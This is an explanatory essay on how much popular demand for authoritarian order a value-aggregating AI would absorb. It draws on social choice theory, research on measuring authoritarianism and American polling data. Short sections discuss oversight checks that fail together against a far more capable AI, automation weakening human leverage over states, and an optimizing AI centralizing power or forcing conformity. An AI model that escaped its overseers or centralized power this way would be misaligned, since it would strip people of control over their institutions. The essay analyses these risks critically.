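# How Much Demand for Authoritarian Order a Value-Aggregating AI Would Inherit

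## What a value-aggregating AI is and why authoritarian demand matters to it

A value-aggregating AI takes its goals or rules of conduct from the combined values of many people. Researchers have proposed such systems as an answer to the question of whose values a powerful AI should follow. If its programmers have no right to decide for everyone else, the population as a whole looks like the fairest source.

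Suppose a country asks a value-aggregating AI to write the rules for its public life, covering what people may publish, where they may demonstrate and what schools must teach. About a third of the population wants the authorities to suppress dissent. Some of these people have always tended to favor suppression, and others changed their minds after a bombing last year. Everyone else dislikes the idea, though many only mildly. How the AI handles the wish for suppression when it combines these values depends on design details that most citizens would never see.

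"Latent demand for authoritarian order" here means a population's preference for enforced conformity and strong authority, including the part that appears only under some conditions. Working out how much of it would reach the AI requires both political psychology, which measures the preference, and social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into a single decision.

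### Stated wishes and extrapolated ones

One family of proposals works from what people want now, as they report it or as their choices reveal it. Its theoretical backing comes from the economist John Harsanyi, whose argument Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, lay out before criticising it. Assume that a utility function can represent each person's preferences: it gives every outcome a number, and higher numbers to outcomes the person likes better. Assume that the AI's own choices have the same orderly structure, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the AI's utility for an outcome x must be a weighted sum of everyone's:

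U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Harsanyi's theorem also requires people to share the same beliefs, which they don't. He thought everyone should be weighted equally. The formula doesn't depend on what a preference is about, so a wish to silence one's neighbours goes into the sum on the same terms as a wish for clean water. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the theorem fits best when people's preferences concern only their own welfare, and that the preferences developers collect need not be limited to this.

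Many chatbots already aggregate values in a modest way, because developers train them partly on human feedback. Raters compare answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. When the ratings come from many people, this is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule in which voters rank the options, higher ranks earn more points, and the option with the most points wins. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a model trained on their ratings will almost certainly cause harm.

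The other family starts from what people would want if they had better information and thought for longer. The best-known example is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed in 2004. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defines it as having the AI do what existing humans would want it to do if they knew what it knew, could think as fast as it does, and understood and controlled themselves better. The AI would act only to the extent that most people would want the same thing under those conditions. *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives the motive that people's current wishes are probably confused, ignorant and sometimes self-destructive. In the imagined country, a system built on stated preferences would count the wish for suppression as it stands, while CEV would count it only if people would still hold it after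 such reflection.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject aggregated preferences as a target. They note that many widely held values conflict with what the big AI companies publicly stand for. One of their examples, an extreme case of enforced conformity, is majority support in several Muslim-majority countries for religious penalties that include death for leaving the faith. They see no neutral option, because a system that matched the world's actual distribution of values would have to either enforce such norms where they dominate or override them by a central design choice.

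### Three decisions that designers cannot hand to the machine

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, treats CEV and systems that learn ethics from the people around them as cases of social choice, and argues that the designers of either must still make ethical decisions. Society has many possible aggregate views, and which one a system produces depends on its designers' decisions about standing (whose views count), measurement (how those views are identified) and aggregation (how they are combined).

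Standing is the question of whose values count. For example, about a quarter of humanity is under fifteen, and young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people, so a system that consults only adults may be less tolerant than one that also consults children. Designers might also want to exclude people with vicious values. Baum worries that someone would then have to define "vicious", and past definitions of who was unfit now look wrong. In the imagined country, excluding everyone who wants dissent suppressed would remove the problem, but the designers could no longer claim to have consulted the population.

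Measurement is how the system finds out what those people value. Baum's example is an environmentalist who drives fast. An autonomous car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from a questionnaire would save fuel, and either could be defended as following her true view. Measured values can differ enormously. Across 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present, annual discount rates ranged from minus 6 percent to infinity. Demand for order raises the same difficulty, because a survey taken in a quiet year may give different results from one taken the week after a bombing.

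The aggregation rule determines how many views are combined into one. If 34 people in a hundred favor suppression and 66 oppose it, a head count rejects it. A rule that adds up strength of feeling would adopt it once the average supporter cared about twice as much as the average opponent. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong preference among 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60 percent. Some systems, intentionally or not, give more weight to persistent people. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it most, and a vocal minority taught it to be obscene.

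Baum argues that these choices cannot all be left to the AI, because any process for choosing the rules needs rules of its own at the start. In the United States, for example, men had to vote on whether women could vote. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which proposes a working pipeline for value aggregation, likewise acknowledges that the make-up of its jury, the selection of questions and the voting rule are all normative choices, and that a democratic appearance could hide an unrepresentative result.

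### Leanings, opinions, regimes and outcomes

People use the word "authoritarian" for several things that don't always occur together. An authoritarian predisposition is a fairly stable leaning towards sameness and obedience over individual autonomy. Someone can have it for decades without it leading her to any particular political opinion, and it may show mainly in how she raises her children. An expressed attitude is an answer to a specific question, such as whether the police should break up a demonstration. People without the predisposition sometimes give authoritarian answers too, especially when they are frightened.

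Support for an autocratic regime is also different. A voter may back a strongman because she expects lower prices or less corruption, and care very little whether her neighbours conform. Such support is also distinct from the outcome, a society with centralized power and little room to live differently.

None of these has to lead to the next, and the outcome can occur without any of the others. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that a single system optimizing on everyone's behalf may force or nudge people towards conformity, since any objective it pursues will settle disagreements that democracies leave open on purpose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise expect that a single AI planner serving humanity's aggregate preferences would risk centralizing immense power, even if its aim were benevolent. A population of convinced liberals could therefore end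 up with an AI that pushes them to conform. That danger deserves attention, but counting it as inherited demand would inflate the estimate.

People can want order and still favor a free society, which can supply quiet streets, shared ceremonies and respect for teachers. Even Kazeev and Phan, who want hard limits on the values an AI may adopt, treat individualism versus collectivism as a legitimate tradeoff in which neither side is plainly right. The desire for order becomes a problem when people want the authorities to make others comply.

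### How an AI differs from an elected government

Democracies have always contained people who would like dissent suppressed, and many have stayed free, partly because turning a preference into policy is hard. A party elected by that third usually needs allies, and courts can strike down its laws. Enforcement takes money and the cooperation of many officials, some of whom stall, and voters can remove the party a few years later.

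An AI with real authority over public rules may face neither courts nor elections. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, approaches this problem by looking at powerful unelected bodies such as central banks. Delegating power to a central bank works because a legislature can monitor the bank, judge its performance and take the power back. If one check fails, others remain. A bank that explains its reasoning badly must still testify, and politicians can still replace its leaders. Rost argues that these checks would fail together if the delegate were an AI far more capable than its overseers, because every check relies on the overseers' ability to judge the AI's performance for themselves. Rost finds that they fail even on the assumption that the AI is at least trying to fulfil its mandate.

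Governments need people to carry out repression, which limits them separately from elections, and AI may weaken this limit even where elections continue. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have stayed roughly aligned with human interests because they needed human participation to function, and that replacing people with machines weakens this influence as well as the vote. The same reasoning applies to dissent, since regimes have needed clerks, informers and soldiers to silence critics, and automated surveillance and policing would need far fewer of them.

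The sharpness of the contrast depends on the arrangement. If the AI only drafts rules for a parliament to vote on, the courts and elections remain in place. Rost also assumes a single very capable agent, and allows that several agents with different objectives might check one another. The concern is greatest for proposals like CEV, which Yudkowsky meant for an autonomous superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

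### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies began to quarrel publicly over giving an AI that kind of authority. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, described a view common inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. People familiar with internal discussions said some employees there agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Leaders of rival companies had been speaking against the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

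Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He called letting AI govern "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He compared the issue to old arguments for autocracy and said that faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Axios stood by its story.

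The chief executives on both sides of the quarrel oppose government by AI, at least in public. Their opposition is less reassuring if AI is going to gain that power anyway. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry has a "silent consensus" that AI will take increasing control of governing bodies and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry expect this because they think it inevitable, whether or not they think it good. Ball urged his listeners to reject the consensus. He adapted the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which considers how people can keep control of their institutions.

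The debate has mostly been about whether to hand decisions over to AI, and much less about which values would guide them. Values do come up in a passage that Mills cites from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei imagines an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, on a basis that could be "derived from human values". Deriving that basis would require making all three of Baum's decisions.

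People also disagree about who would make them. Amodei suggested in February that representative governments might have input into the constitution that sets out Claude's principles, though he added that he wouldn't do it today because legislatures are too slow. Lovely (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that when companies consult the public, they alone decide whether and how to use the answers.

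### The steps of an estimate

An estimate of how much authoritarian demand such an AI would inherit can follow the preference from the population to the finished rules:

1. How many people hold the preference in ordinary times?
2. How much does threat add, whether by bringing out a predisposition or by winning over people who lack one?
3. How much of the resulting demand does the aggregation rule pass on?
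4. How much would reflection remove?
5. How much of the remainder would safeguards stop?

Reflection matters only for systems that work from extrapolated wishes, and in those it would take place before the aggregation.

Under majority vote on a single yes-or-no question, a preference that 34 percent of people hold has no effect on the outcome, but a scare that raises support to 51 percent makes it decisive. A rule that sums strength of feeling responds to each new supporter and each increase in intensity, although the final choice can still flip suddenly. Average demand in calm years is therefore a poor guide to what either system would inherit, unless one also knows when and how often the system measures preferences.

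## How to measure a preference for authoritarian order

Direct questions are a poor way to count the people who want enforced conformity. Few people call themselves authoritarian, and someone who wants dissent suppressed will usually say they want decency or public safety. Psychologists have tried less direct questions for more than seventy years, and they still disagree about what the answers mean.

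### From a personality type to a predisposition

Modern research on authoritarianism starts with *The Authoritarian Personality*, which Theodor Adorno and three colleagues published in 1950. They wanted to explain the appeal of fascism and, drawing on Freud, argued that family upbringing could produce a type of person who was hostile to minorities and ready to follow antidemocratic leaders. The type had nine components, including submission to authority, superstition, cynicism and an exaggerated concern with sex. Scores on their questionnaire, the F scale (F for fascism), rose with anti-Semitism and conservatism (Vasilopoulos and Robinson 2024, *Authoritarianism, Political Attitudes, and Vote Choice*).

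The F scale's basic flaw was that agreeing with a statement always counted as the authoritarian answer, so a person who tends to agree with any statement would look like a potential fascist. Its nine components also correlated only weakly, which is odd if they belong to a single personality type. Critics also objected that no evidence could refute the Freudian theory behind the scale. Sorrentino, Prott and colleagues (2025), in *A New Measure of Authoritarianism*, add the Cold War complaint that Adorno's group had looked for authoritarians only on the right.

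The psychologist Bob Altemeyer tried to fix the scale in 1981. He kept three components: submission to the authorities a person sees as legitimate, aggression that those authorities seem to approve, and attachment to convention. He explained authoritarianism through social learning instead of Freudian theory, and held that later experience can change it. His right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) scale mixes statements that favor authoritarianism with statements that oppose it, so that a habit of agreeing with statements should cancel out.

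High RWA scores correlated with prejudice and with voting for far-right parties, but critics suspected that the scale's items made these correlations too easy to obtain. Some items concern censorship or people who defy convention, so a researcher who uses the answers to explain support for censorship has measured the same opinion twice. The wording also resembles the speeches of far-right leaders, which could by itself produce a correlation with voting for them.

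The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Karen Stenner responded in 1997 with a measure that left out political questions. They argued that every society has to trade individual autonomy against social control, and that people differ in which they would rather give up. In their account, a leaning towards control is the authoritarian predisposition, and intolerance is one of its possible consequences. To measure the predisposition without mentioning its consequences, they used questions about raising children that the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, has asked since 1992.

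In *How authoritarian parenting attitudes explain our political divides* (Grossmann 2026), Christopher Federico defended this approach while conceding that no question is completely free of politics. He also defended people who score high, saying that conformity and obedience are essential to social cohesion up to a point and that submitting to authority is often a sensible response to danger. Other researchers have suggested more neutral labels for the two ends of the scale, "fixed" and "fluid", but Federico and his co-authors kept the older term "authoritarian" to preserve the link with earlier research.

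Some psychologists think the repairs went too far. Jaime Napier and John Jost objected in 2008 that Feldman's version reduces authoritarianism to convention and obedience, and leaves out cynicism and rigid thinking. Sorrentino and colleagues return to all nine of Adorno's components. They point out that recent right-wing movements often defy established authority, for example by opposing COVID-19 restrictions, and that a scale built around submission handles this poorly. Their nine-item questionnaire explained up to 17 percent of the variation in German respondents' attitudes, and up to 20 percent in American respondents', on top of what established RWA scales explained. But one item is a complaint that talk of sexual harassment has turned compliments into "sexual assault", so the questionnaire has the same circularity as earlier scales. The researchers also recruited heavily from right-wing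 social media groups, so the gain might be smaller in a representative sample.

### Conservatism, dominance and the wish for safety

Conservatives want to keep established arrangements, while people with an authoritarian predisposition want others to be alike and to obey. Whether that predisposition makes them conservative depends on what their society has established. When Sam McFarland and colleagues compared Russians and Americans in the 1990s, they found that authoritarian Americans favored conservative economic policies, while authoritarian Russians favored economic equality, in line with the Soviet norms they had learned.

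Even prejudice can depend on local norms. In Singapore, where the government had promoted diversity for decades, Arne Roets and colleagues found that more authoritarian people were more favorable to multiculturalism. In *Social Equality Is Rather Threatening Than Normative to Authoritarians*, Hadarics and Kende (2025) tested whether this holds generally, using the World Values Survey, which polls people in dozens of countries. They found instead that the link between authoritarianism and prejudice was stronger in countries where minorities and women had more equal standing. The Singapore result therefore shows that official tolerance can win authoritarians over, but gives little reason to expect that it usually will.

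Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups to stand above others. *Personality traits are directly associated with anti-black prejudice in the United States* measures it alongside authoritarianism in the same American survey, using different questions. The dominance items cover topics such as whether the country would be better off worrying less about equality, and none of them concerns obedience. A man could want his own ethnic group on top without caring how anyone dresses or prays, while his neighbour might want a village of equals who all live the same way. The two preferences often occur together, and Sorrentino and colleagues found a strong correlation between their authoritarianism scale and dominance orientation. But an AI would receive different requests from them, for unequal rights in one case and uniform rules in the other.

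The wish for safety is harder to separate from authoritarianism. Nearly everyone wants to be safe from crime, so wanting safety doesn't by itself indicate an authoritarian predisposition. Hadarics and Kende describe two theories of how the two are related. According to Feldman and Stenner, people with the predisposition want sameness for its own sake and are alarmed by normative threat. The psychologist John Duckitt holds that they want collective security, and value conformity because it makes society predictable. If Duckitt is right, a government that made life safer by other means could reduce the demand for conformity, whereas Feldman and Stenner's theory implies that unfamiliar religions would disturb some people even in a perfectly safe city. The child-rearing questions can't show which theory is right, because a parent may want obedience for either reason.

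### The dispute over left-wing authoritarianism

Altemeyer's label "right-wing authoritarian" misleads people about whom his definition covers. A loyal Soviet citizen who denounced dissidents fits the definition, because he was submitting to established authorities and attacking people they disapproved of. Someone who wants to overthrow the present authorities and then enforce a new orthodoxy doesn't fit it. Altemeyer looked for people like that on the left, found almost none, and compared the left-wing authoritarian to the Loch Ness monster.

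Thomas Costello and colleagues thought earlier research had used the wrong questionnaire to look for left-wing authoritarians. In *Clarifying the Structure and Nature of Left-Wing Authoritarianism* (2021), they used data from six samples to build a new one and examined whether its scores predicted aggressive behavior. *Shining the Light on Left-Wing Authoritarianism*, which adapts the questionnaire for Germany, reproduces some of its statements. One is "University authorities are right to ban hateful speech from campus", and another is that classroom discussions should protect students from disturbing ideas.

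Agreeing with either statement does mean wanting an authority to restrict what people say. But a student might support a campus ban because she has seen classmates abused, without otherwise feeling any attachment to authority. The circularity objection therefore applies to measuring authoritarianism on the left too, since the questionnaire may be measuring opinions about speech rather than personality. The Russian evidence doesn't settle the matter, because those egalitarian authoritarians had grown up under the norms they were defending.

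Whether left-wing authoritarians share a psychology with right-wing ones matters less for estimating what an AI would inherit, because the AI would receive their requests to silence people either way. A study that relied on the right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) scale would miss much of this demand. The child-rearing scale might miss much of it too, because a person can value curiosity in children and still want certain opinions kept off campus.

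### Three instruments and one respondent

Suppose that Ruth, a retired nurse who votes for a left-wing party, answers all three kinds of question that researchers use most.

The child-rearing scale comes first. The interviewer explains that both qualities in a pair may be important, and asks which one matters more for a child to have:

- independence or respect for elders
- self-reliance or obedience
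- being considerate or being well behaved
- curiosity or good manners

Choosing the second quality in a pair earns one point, so scores run from 0 to 4. Ruth, who raised four children on a nurse's pay, chooses it every time, scoring 4. In 2021 Andrew Engelhardt, Stanley Feldman and Marc Hetherington proposed four more pairs in a paper now published as *Advancing the Measurement of Authoritarianism* (2023). Their authoritarian answers are polite, orderly, disciplined and loyal. Ruth picks polite and orderly but not disciplined or loyal, which brings her total to 6 out of 8.

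International surveys often lack these pairs, so Hadarics and Kende used a checklist in the World Values Survey. They added a point each for obedience, good manners and religious faith, and subtracted one each for independence, imagination and tolerance. A devout parent therefore scores as more authoritarian simply for wanting her children to share her religion.

The original RWA scale has 30 statements, which people rate from 1 (strong disagreement) to 9 (strong agreement). One calls for a strong leader who will "crush evil" and return the country to its true path. Ruth dislikes that sort of talk and gives it a 1. Another says it would be best for everyone if the authorities censored magazines to keep disgusting material out of people's hands. Ruth remembers the magazines the corner shop used to display and gives it a 6. Her average for the two is 3.5, below the midpoint of 5.

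Finally, the World Values Survey asks people to rate several ways of governing their country, including "having a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". Answers run from very good to very bad, and Ruth says very bad.

| Instrument | Ruth's answers | Score | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-rearing scale, four pairs | The authoritarian quality every time | 4 out of 4 | Very strong predisposition |
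| Child-rearing scale, eight pairs | The same, plus polite and orderly | 6 out of 8 | Fairly strong predisposition |
| RWA scale, two sample statements | 1 for the leader, 6 for censorship | 3.5 on a scale of 1 to 9 | Mildly anti-authoritarian |
| Strong-leader question | Very bad | Lowest of four | Firm democrat |

All of these results could be accurate. Ruth believes in manners and rules, and she thinks prime ministers should follow rules too. The man next door wants his daughters to be independent and a strongman to bring prices down, so his scores might be the opposite of hers. Federico told Grossmann that his group neither defines nor measures authoritarianism in a way that assumes a fixed connection with support for authoritarian government.

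Large samples show similar disagreement. *Measuring Authoritarianism* compares several popular scales, including three versions of RWA, the left-wing scale and the child-rearing questions, using 31,767 people in 17 countries. It found no sign that the scales measure one shared trait. Within a scale, statements grouped together mainly by whether they were worded positively or negatively, so the habit of agreeing that distorted the F scale was still affecting answers decades after Altemeyer's correction. Six RWA statements about freedom of ideas and expression were an exception. The paper suggests that disapproval of differing beliefs may be close to the core of authoritarianism. Researchers can ask about that directly, rather than through questions about children or magazines.

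### Whether the questions mean the same to everyone

Black Americans score far higher than white Americans on the child-rearing scale. In *Authoritarianism in Black and White* (2014), Efrén Pérez and Marc Hetherington argue that most of this gap comes from the scale itself. The scale assumes that a parent who enforces conformity in a child resembles a citizen who would enforce it in people of lower social standing. They argue that this analogy comes naturally to members of a dominant group, because their position in society matches their position at home, but fails for people whose group has been subjected to such enforcement.

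They tested this with multi-group factor analysis, which checks whether each question relates to the underlying trait in the same way for both groups, and found that the questions didn't. Among white respondents, the scores correlated strongly with the attitudes they should predict, but among Black respondents they rarely did. In an experiment about illegal immigration, the same scale was also associated with different patterns of intolerance in the two groups. A high score from a Black respondent may therefore be a good indicator of how she raises children but a poor one of what she wants the police to do.

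Federico interprets the difference another way. In his group's data, the predisposition correlates with conservative views on gender, morality, religion and public order to a similar degree among white, Black and Hispanic Americans, but with views on race and immigration mainly among whites. He argues that racial hierarchy feels like order to people near the top of it but makes life less predictable for everyone else. If he is right, the scale does measure something common to all three groups, although the same score predicts different demands in different groups. Under either explanation, Black Americans' higher average scores don't show that they want more repression.

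Changing a single word can also affect the scores. In *Boys, girls, and children*, Peterson and Swartz (2025) ran three online experiments with 650, 1,684 and 2,446 Americans. They randomly assigned people to questions about the qualities that matter in a child, a boy or a girl. They expected higher scores for girls because of the stereotype that girls should be polite and eager to please.

The scores for girls were much lower. In the first experiment, according to *Appendix A* of the paper, the average on the four pairs was 2.14 for a child, 2.16 for a boy and 1.18 for a girl. The scores for respect for elders and obedience fell the most. Across the three experiments, between 41 and 52 percent of people preferred obedience to self-reliance in a child, but only 14 or 15 percent preferred it in a girl. Peterson and Swartz say they have no good explanation. Their best guess is that people who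 read "girl" suspected a test for sexism and answered accordingly. The change was greatest among people with little hostility towards women, which would fit that guess.

The problem is probably milder in ordinary surveys. When Peterson and Swartz put the standard questions to another 1,015 people and then asked whom they had pictured, 61 percent said neither a boy nor a girl. The wording also barely changed how the scores correlated with party, ideology or most policy opinions. A researcher who wants to know whether authoritarian people oppose immigration can therefore keep using the scale with some confidence. The scale is less useful for estimating how many people are authoritarian, because that depends on the level of the scores.

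### Which comes first, the predisposition or the politics

Feldman and Stenner assume that the predisposition comes first and shapes political opinions. If political opinions also change people's answers to the child-rearing questions, the scale partly measures the politics it was meant to leave out.

Bakker, Lelkes and Malka (2021), in *Reconsidering the Link Between Self-Reported Personality Traits and Political Preferences*, tested whether traits and preferences influence each other. They used surveys that questioned the same people three times, over eleven years in the Netherlands, five in Germany and four in the United States. The American survey measured authoritarianism by how people ranked obedience against thinking for oneself. People with conservative views on abortion or gay rights tended to become more authoritarian by the next interview, even after accounting for their earlier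 level of authoritarianism. Authoritarianism also predicted later opinions on those issues. Party loyalty and views on welfare did not predict later authoritarianism.

The same researchers then ran an experiment on 2,020 Americans whose political views they had already recorded. Some participants first answered questions about politics, and the rest answered questions about browsing the internet. Everyone then completed the four child-rearing pairs. Ideology and authoritarianism were more closely linked among those who answered the political questions first, because liberals in that group gave slightly less authoritarian answers, while conservatives' answers didn't change. The effect was small, and it was not statistically significant when the researchers used party identification instead of ideology.

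Vasilopoulos and Robinson surveyed the same British respondents four times between 2016 and 2018. When they compared different people, they found, in line with most studies, that those at the top of the child-rearing scale were more opposed to immigration than those at the bottom, by 16 percentage points. They then compared each person's answers over time, which removes the influence of anything stable about the person, such as upbringing. In this comparison, a move from the bottom of the scale to the top went with a change of only about 2 points, and the link between the scale and voting disappeared. Shifts in views on immigration came before shifts in authoritarianism, and they found no reliable effect in the other direction.

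The evidence for this last result is thin. The effect was small and appeared only after the researchers adjusted for changes in age, income and social grade. A ten-year study in New Zealand, which used the RWA scale, found that authoritarianism and prejudice influenced each other, with authoritarianism having the stronger effect. When Bakker and colleagues applied the British type of analysis to their own surveys, they found no influence in either direction. They distrust that result because surveys held years apart can miss changes that happen together. This objection is weaker for the British surveys, which were only six to twelve months apart.

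Defenders of the scale point to its stability. Federico's co-author Christopher Weber told Grossmann that scores from one survey to the next correlate at about 0.86 after correction for measurement error, which is higher than for party loyalty. He added that authoritarianism is partly heritable. Engelhardt, Feldman and Hetherington also conclude that the scale is independent of a wide range of political attitudes. The fairest reading of the evidence so far is probably that the trait is this stable but still shifts slightly under political pressure. A mention of politics in a survey doesn't turn people into authoritarians, but a few years of bitter argument over immigration might raise a population's scores without changing its underlying character.

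### Which questions to ask, and what an AI would misread

The child-rearing scale is best for finding people whose demand for order might emerge later, because it doesn't require them to have a political demand today. It works best within one country and one ethnic group, with fixed wording, and before any questions about politics. Specific questions about who may speak, publish or assemble are better for measuring what people want from the authorities now. Of the scales in the 17-country comparison, a six-item measure of political intolerance gave the most comparable results across groups. The RWA scale can also measure current demands, as long as researchers don't then use it to explain them. Strong-leader questions suit studies of support for autocratic regimes.

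A value-aggregating AI would mostly collect opinions, by asking people what the rules should be or learning from which answers they preferred. Few designers would think to ask about child-rearing, so in a quiet year the AI would overlook people who have the predisposition but no current grievance. Adding the child-rearing answers could produce the opposite mistake. If the AI inferred how Ruth wants adults governed from her views on children, it would attribute to her wishes that she rejects when asked. If it compared group averages, it might also wrongly conclude that Black Americans want stricter enforcement than white Americans do.

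Consulting people about an AI's rules is itself a political occasion. If the experiment by Bakker and colleagues is a guide, liberals would describe themselves as slightly less authoritarian than they do at other times, so the consultation would record a wider divide between liberals and conservatives than exists in daily life.

Question wording could matter more than any of this. In the third experiment by Peterson and Swartz, 52 percent of respondents preferred obedience to self-reliance when asked about a child, but only 15 percent did when asked about a girl. An AI that followed the majority would teach obedience after the first question and self-reliance after the second. Its designers could catch the problem by wording the question several ways and treating the preference as unsettled if the majority changes, but they would still have to decide what the AI should do in the meantime.

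## How many people hold it

Since 2024, pollsters have found authoritarian preferences in 16 to 43 percent of Americans. The results differ mostly because pollsters asked different questions, and partly because they asked at different times. International figures vary even more, and also depend on whether one counts countries or people.

### What Americans agree with

The Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI), an American polling organization, gave a four-statement version of the RWA scale to more than 5,000 adults in June 2024. The statement about a strong leader who will crush evil was the most popular, with 62 percent agreeing. The others call for smashing "perversions", for obeying the authorities and getting rid of "rotten apples", and for tough leaders who will "silence the troublemakers spreading bad ideas". PRRI turns each person's answers into a score from 0 to 1 and treats 0.60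 or more as high, so someone can score high by agreeing mildly with most of the statements. PRRI's *One Leader Under God* reports that 43 percent of Americans scored high and 37 percent scored low.

PRRI's *Inside the Authoritarian-Christian Nationalism Link* reports that the share of high scorers had fallen to 35 percent by the organization's September 2025 American Values Survey. The four statements were worded identically in both surveys, so a change of questions can't explain the drop. The entire drop was in the "very high" group, which shrank from 21 percent to 13, while the "high" group stayed at 22.

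Both totals probably overstate how many people want conformity enforced. Agreeing with any of the four statements counts as authoritarian, so people who tend to agree with whatever they are asked get higher scores. The statements also combine several demands, so a churchgoer who wants a return to traditional values but doesn't want to silence anyone must accept or reject both together.

PRRI's 2024 respondents also answered four child-rearing questions, and 41 percent scored high. Most preferred good manners to curiosity and respect for elders to independence, but 62 percent preferred self-reliance to obedience. When PRRI used the same approach in 2016, 57 percent scored high. The share fell by 15 points among Republicans, 21 among independents and 19 among Democrats, so a change in one party can't explain the drop, although differences between the two surveys might explain some of it.

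Of the 43 percent of Americans who scored high on the RWA scale, 56 percent also scored high on the child-rearing scale, so about 24 percent of all Americans scored high on both. Since 41 percent scored high on the child-rearing scale, 60 percent scored high on at least one (43 + 41 − 24). A researcher could therefore use the same interviews to put the authoritarian share of the population at 24, 41, 43 or 60 percent.

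### What they would let a government do

Far fewer of the same respondents wanted to give a president specific powers. Twenty percent thought presidents should be able to limit opposing parties, and 19 percent thought they should be able to ignore Congress or the Supreme Court. PRRI found that even among high scorers, about a third or fewer agreed. High scorers were 43 percent of respondents, so they contributed at most about 14 of the 20 percentage points for limiting opposing parties. At least about 6 points came from people who had not scored high.

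A survey by the Pell Center, a research institute at Salve Regina University, found that support for one such act rises along the child-rearing scale. The center questioned 2,034 registered voters between May 4 and May 12, 2026, using the eight-pair version of the scale, and sorted them into five levels (Sonder, 2026, *Authoritarian Attitudes and Democratic Norms in America*). It also asked whether they would support the government censoring media that attack their own party more than the other one. Overall, 16 percent said yes.

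| Level on the child-rearing scale | Republican or leaning Republican | Support censoring hostile media | Support expected from party alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 11% | 3% | 8% |
| 2 | 34% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 49% | 18% | 18% |
| 4 | 67% | 26% | 23% |
| 5 (highest) | 80% | 33% | 26% |

Support for censorship is eleven times as high at the top level as at the bottom, but 56 percent of the top group still opposed it. Party accounts for much of the rise. Thirty-one percent of Republicans supported censorship, compared with 6 percent of independents and 5 percent of Democrats. The last column applies those rates to the mix of parties at each level to show what support would be if parenting views made no difference within a party. The actual figures match that prediction almost exactly in the middle of the scale, and parenting views make a difference beyond party only towards the ends.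 This calculation may understate how much the scale explains, because a predisposition that draws people to the Republican Party would show up here as an effect of party.

Sonder does not report how many voters fall into each level, so the survey can't be used to estimate how common the predisposition is. In its results, an AI that inferred political wishes from parenting views and assumed that everyone at level 5 supported censorship would be wrong about two out of three of them.

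### Answers that follow the presidency

The AmericasBarometer, a survey project based at Vanderbilt University, asks people whether a strong leader is good for government "even if the leader bends the rules to get things done". The Environics Institute, a Canadian research body, asked 1,600 American adults this question in October 2025. Thirty-seven percent called it good and 37 percent called it bad, according to the institute's *Public support for autocratic leaders in Canada and the USA*. In 2021, 21 percent had called it good and 44 percent bad. Among men aged 18 to 34, the share calling it good rose from 30 to 59 percent over the same period.

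Most of the recent change came from Republicans. In 2023, when Joe Biden was president, Democrats were slightly more likely than Republicans to support a strong leader who bends the rules. By 2025, when Donald Trump was president, Republican support had risen by about 34 points to 58 percent, according to Good Authority's *More Republicans now support “strong leaders” who “bend the rules”* (2026). Good Authority, a political science site, also found that approval for a president closing Congress and governing without it depends on whose party holds the presidency.

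A predisposition that forms early and changes slowly can't rise by 34 points in two years. Many respondents seem to have taken a question about a form of government as a question about the president at the time. Partisanship may not be the whole explanation, though, because Democratic support rose only a little under Biden. Good Authority suggests that Republicans may be less committed to democratic limits when they hold power, but notes that the data cover too few presidencies to tell whether the jump reflects opportunism or something specific to Trump. A Democratic win in 2028 would provide a test.

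On PRRI's scale, the share of Republicans scoring high on the RWA statements fell from 67 percent in 2024 to 56 percent in 2025, even as Republicans became more supportive of leaders who bend the rules. The wording may explain the drop. The statements describe a country in crisis that must find its way back, and Republicans had become more optimistic about the country's direction. Only 24 percent of them thought it was on the wrong track in 2025, according to PRRI's *Darkening Mood and Shifting Political Loyalties Ahead of Midterm Elections* (2026). The share of Democrats scoring high also fell, from 28 percent to 18 percent, perhaps because "tough leaders" now made them think of Trump. If these explanations are right, a change of president can raise one measure of authoritarianism and lower another within the same party.

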